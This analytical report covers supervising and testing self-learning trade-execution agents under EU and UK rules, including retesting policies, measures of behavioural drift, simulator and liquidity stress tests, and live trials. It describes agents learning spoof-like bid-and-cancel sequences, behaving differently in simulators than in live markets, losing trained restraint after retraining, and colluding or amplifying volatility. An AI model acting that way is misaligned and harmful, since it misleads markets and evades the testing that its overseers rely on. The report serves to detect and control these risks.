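ESMA's briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a trading objective, such as execution optimisation, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. One or more algorithms may carry out that logic. The definition fills a gap in the underlying rules, which never specified what distinguishes one strategy from another, as Linklaters notes in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Firms have to test each strategy before using it and again after any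 material change.

In CMS's summary, a change is material if it could affect how an algorithm behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. The firm must timestamp, approve and record each one.

Suppose an agent updates its neural network's weights every night using that day's trades. Any update may alter its behaviour, so on a literal reading the firm has to retest the agent every day.

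A firm could reply that the algorithm includes the learning rule, so a nightly update is part of its design. An ordinary VWAP program also revises its forecast of trading volume every day, and hardly anyone would call that a new program. The comparison is weak for most learning agents, because a new volume forecast can only make the program trade somewhat earlier or later, while new weights can change any decision the agent is allowed to make. It is stronger for an agent with very few permitted actions. If an agent can only sell, within narrow limits on speed, no update to its weights can turn it into a spoofer.

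The firm could test every update, test only those that change behaviour by more than a set amount, or freeze the weights and release new versions on a schedule. The table compares the staff time each option would take over 250 trading days, assuming that a full test takes four hours and that 12 updates exceed the threshold.

| Policy | Full tests a year | Staff hours | Updates traded without a full test | Delay before the agent uses new lessons |
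|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every daily update | 250 | 1,000 | 0 | About a day |
| Test large changes in behaviour | 12 | 48 | 238 | About a day |
| Freeze weights, release quarterly | 4 | 16 | 0 | Up to three months |

Testing every update is the simplest policy to state, but a person who approves 250 nearly identical test reports a year will probably stop reading them closely. If the agent updates after every order instead of every night, a full test each time is impossible.

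### Measuring a change in behaviour

The second policy needs a number for how much the agent has changed. For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, the firm can present the old and new versions with the same state s and calculate

D(s) = ½ Σₐ |π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)|

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a. D is 0 if both versions choose every action with the same probability, and 1 if they have no action in common.

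An average of D over many states can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose the firm uses 1,000 states, ten of them from thin markets. In those ten, the new version shifts 90 percentage points of probability from waiting to posting a large bid, and nothing changes elsewhere. D is 0.9 in the thin markets, but its average over all the states is 0.009, so the update would pass a threshold of 0.02. The firm should group the states by depth and apply the threshold to each group's average.

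Small updates can also add up. If each daily update has a D of 0.005, always in the same direction, none exceeds the 0.02 threshold for a test, yet after 100 days the agent may behave quite differently. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version, instead of the previous day's, would trigger a test on the fifth day.

The choice of states also limits what the firm can learn from the comparison. If the old version never posted bids during a sale, its records contain no state in which it had a bid waiting to trade. The firm could then see that the new version posts a bid, but not that it withdraws the bid whenever a seller approaches.

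### Freezing the weights

Under the third policy, the version that trades does not learn. A copy learns in the background from the same data, and the firm tests it before each release.

The client pays for the delay through worse execution. If three months of new data would improve execution by 0.3 basis points, and the improvement builds up steadily, the frozen agent loses an average of 0.15 basis points over that period. On 10 billion dollars of orders a year, that is 150,000 dollars. The delay could cost much more after a sudden change in the market, although the firm could release a new version early or switch to a simple program in the meantime.

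A firm still has to monitor an agent after freezing its weights, because the agent's behaviour can change. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch regulator AFM, warns that a self-learning algorithm's actions can drift through changes in data or feedback from the market, even if its code stays the same. An agent that receives its own recent trades as inputs can also adapt while executing an order.

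Scheduled releases nevertheless seem the best default for clients' orders. They give the firm time to test each version properly, and they let an investigator later rerun the exact version that was trading. The measure of behavioural change still helps the firm decide how thoroughly to test each release.

The AFM warns that any retraining can also undo earlier safeguards. For example, if an execution agent's original training penalised suspicious orders but its updates use only live shortfall, the agent may lose its restraint because such orders are no longer penalised. If the market is calm for months, updates that fit those conditions may also overwrite what the network had learned about thin markets. Each release should therefore be tested again on the old stress scenarios, including those that earlier versions passed.

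The AFM recommends that firms at least document model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. Daily updates make these records longer but not much harder to keep, since saving 250 sets of weights a year takes little storage.

### A test plan

The most useful tests for these risks put the agent in a market that responds to it. The firm can run the new version in a reactive simulator, then repeat the same market with the current version, with TWAP, and with no agent. Each simulated trader needs its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise the agent's first order changes which numbers the other traders receive, and the runs differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's influence.

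The firm can then compare the order logs, including other traders' orders. If prices regularly rise after the agent posts bids, and the agent sells before cancelling them, somebody should investigate. Repeating the test with those bids disabled would show how much they contribute to the agent's results.

Simulator tests don't show how real traders would respond. Running the agent in several simulators with different rules helps, because a tactic that works in only one may depend on a quirk of that simulator. But all the simulators may share a mistake.

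An agent may also behave differently in a simulator than on an exchange. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. An execution agent can do this without any concept of a test. If queues are shorter in the simulator, it can learn one response to short queues and another to long ones. The firm can check for this by training a separate program to distinguish simulated order books from real ones. If that program can easily tell them apart, the agent has the information to do so too.

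### Taking away the depth

RTS 6 requires firms to test their systems with twice the peak message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests check whether the computers can cope with a busy market, but not what the agent does when the resting orders disappear.

A liquidity test could remove 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the resting orders when the agent is halfway through executing its own order, and slow the arrival of new ones. In some runs, trading volume should rise at the same time, as it did on 6 May 2010. Suppose an agent normally sends buy orders for 2,000 shares when 10,000 are on offer. If only 1,000 remain, an agent that has learned only a fixed pace will still try to buy 2,000, while one that responds to depth will buy much less or wait.

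The test should also include several copies of the agent. Suppose 1,000 shares are on offer and ten copies each limit themselves to 20 per cent of the visible depth. Each copy looks cautious because it tries to buy only 200 shares, but together they try to buy 2,000. The AFM similarly recommends testing models for synchronised reactions and urges supervisors to look beyond individual strategies to their interactions.

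The firm does not have its competitors' agents, so copies of its own are only a rough substitute. It also has to choose how liquidity disappears in the test. An agent that passes when orders vanish evenly may still fail when they vanish only on one side, or when they return briefly and vanish again.

### Trials with real orders

Given RTS 6's preset limits, a small live trial is the natural next step. The firm can randomly assign similar client orders to the new version or its predecessor, then compare costs, cancellations and fill rates. It should randomise by day or by stock, because simultaneous orders in the same stock affect each other's prices.

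Such a trial is too small to find rare behaviour. If the agent misbehaves in one order in 1,000, a trial of 300 orders has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The firm would need about 3,000 orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Differences in cost are even harder to establish. Suppose the cost of individual orders has a standard deviation of 30 basis points and the new version saves one basis point on average. A conventional test would need about 14,000 orders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving. Order logs are usually more informative than costs at this stage, because each parent order produces many placements and cancellations.

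A trial with small orders also doesn't show how the agent would behave with large ones. As the Apple data showed, a 100-share bid barely tilts the average order book. An agent whose bids are capped at that size may therefore post no misleading bids until the firm lifts the cap. The firm should raise limits in stages and repeat the log comparison at each stage.

Even then, random assignment reveals only an average effect. It can't establish whether one particular order caused one particular liquidity gap.

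### What supervisors have warned about

The AFM's report describes almost exactly the behaviour that these tests look for. A self-learning algorithm trying to sell may learn that placing buy orders raises the price, without assessing whether those orders mislead anyone. The AFM gives this as an illustration and reports no case of it on an exchange. The report's example of an agent that meets its objective but defeats its purpose is a boat-racing game in which the agent drove in circles to collect bonus points. Byrd's simulated spoofer is more direct evidence, but it comes from an artificial market.

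The Bank of England's warnings are mainly about many agents reacting together. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches and of including public policy objectives in what agents optimise. But she also said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

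In November, Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The later warning is about what agents could do, so it does not contradict the earlier assessment of what the Bank had observed.

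The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also from November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The incidents are a reason to take the warnings seriously, but they are not evidence about execution agents, which usually have a narrow task and few possible actions.

Figures on use are also limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed results come from 105 firms and do not represent the whole sector. With that sample, 2 per cent is about two firms. The percentages cover agents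 in any part of a firm's business, not just trading.

More relevant evidence may come from simulations. In an April letter to lawmakers, the Bank of England said it was testing for herding among AI agents and rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Its Logos project simulates AI agents as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter. Portfolio managers decide what to own, so the results may do more to explain why many large orders arrive at once than how agents execute them.

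### Whether existing controls are enough

Firms can reasonably argue that learning agents need no new rules. The existing rules apply however a program was made, and the firm remains responsible for it. Limits on price and size work equally well on orders from a learning agent and from a hand-coded program, and staff can stop either with the kill function. Surveillance also checks trades afterwards. Extra rules for learning agents might push firms towards older programs that are worse for clients and no easier to supervise.

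The FCA's position is similar for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers, according to Legal 500.

This case is strongest for mistakes that show up in a single order. If a faulty agent tries to buy a million shares instead of a thousand, a size limit blocks the order, and nobody has to understand the neural network. The case is much weaker for harmful sequences of ordinary orders.

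The agent in the earlier thought experiment repeatedly posted one small offer and three bids for 500 units, then cancelled the bids. If the firm's controls allow up to 1,000 units and 100,000 dollars per order, prices within 2 per cent of the market, and 50 messages a second, all 1,600 of the agent's orders in the month pass every check. The largest order is worth 25,000 dollars, every price is within 0.1 per cent of the market, and a whole round takes seven messages.

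Real-time monitoring would not prevent the first round either, because an alert that arrives five seconds later comes long after the bids have gone. It could still prevent most of the other 399 rounds, provided that the monitoring system detects the pattern and somebody acts on the alert. However, using the kill function leaves the client's order unfinished and removes the agent's genuine orders from the book. If many firms used it during the same panic, they would make the market thinner.

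A pre-trade check could take earlier orders into account, for example by rejecting any bid while the same client has an offer in the market. That would block all three bids in every round, but it would miss Cartea and colleagues' agent, whose large bid expires before it posts the offer. Extending the ban to ten seconds after the last order on the other side would catch that sequence too, but it would also block some legitimate changes of direction.

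RTS 6 already requires firms to prevent such behaviour, so the weakness lies mostly in what they choose to test and monitor. A requirement to test agents in thin, reactive markets and examine their sequences of orders would be more useful than a new rule that merely required "adequate testing of AI", which would add little. However, regulators have no public case from live trading to show how much harm the more specific requirement would prevent.

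The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. If those reports include agents that firms stopped during a live trial, regulators could learn how often the problem occurs without waiting for an enforcement case.
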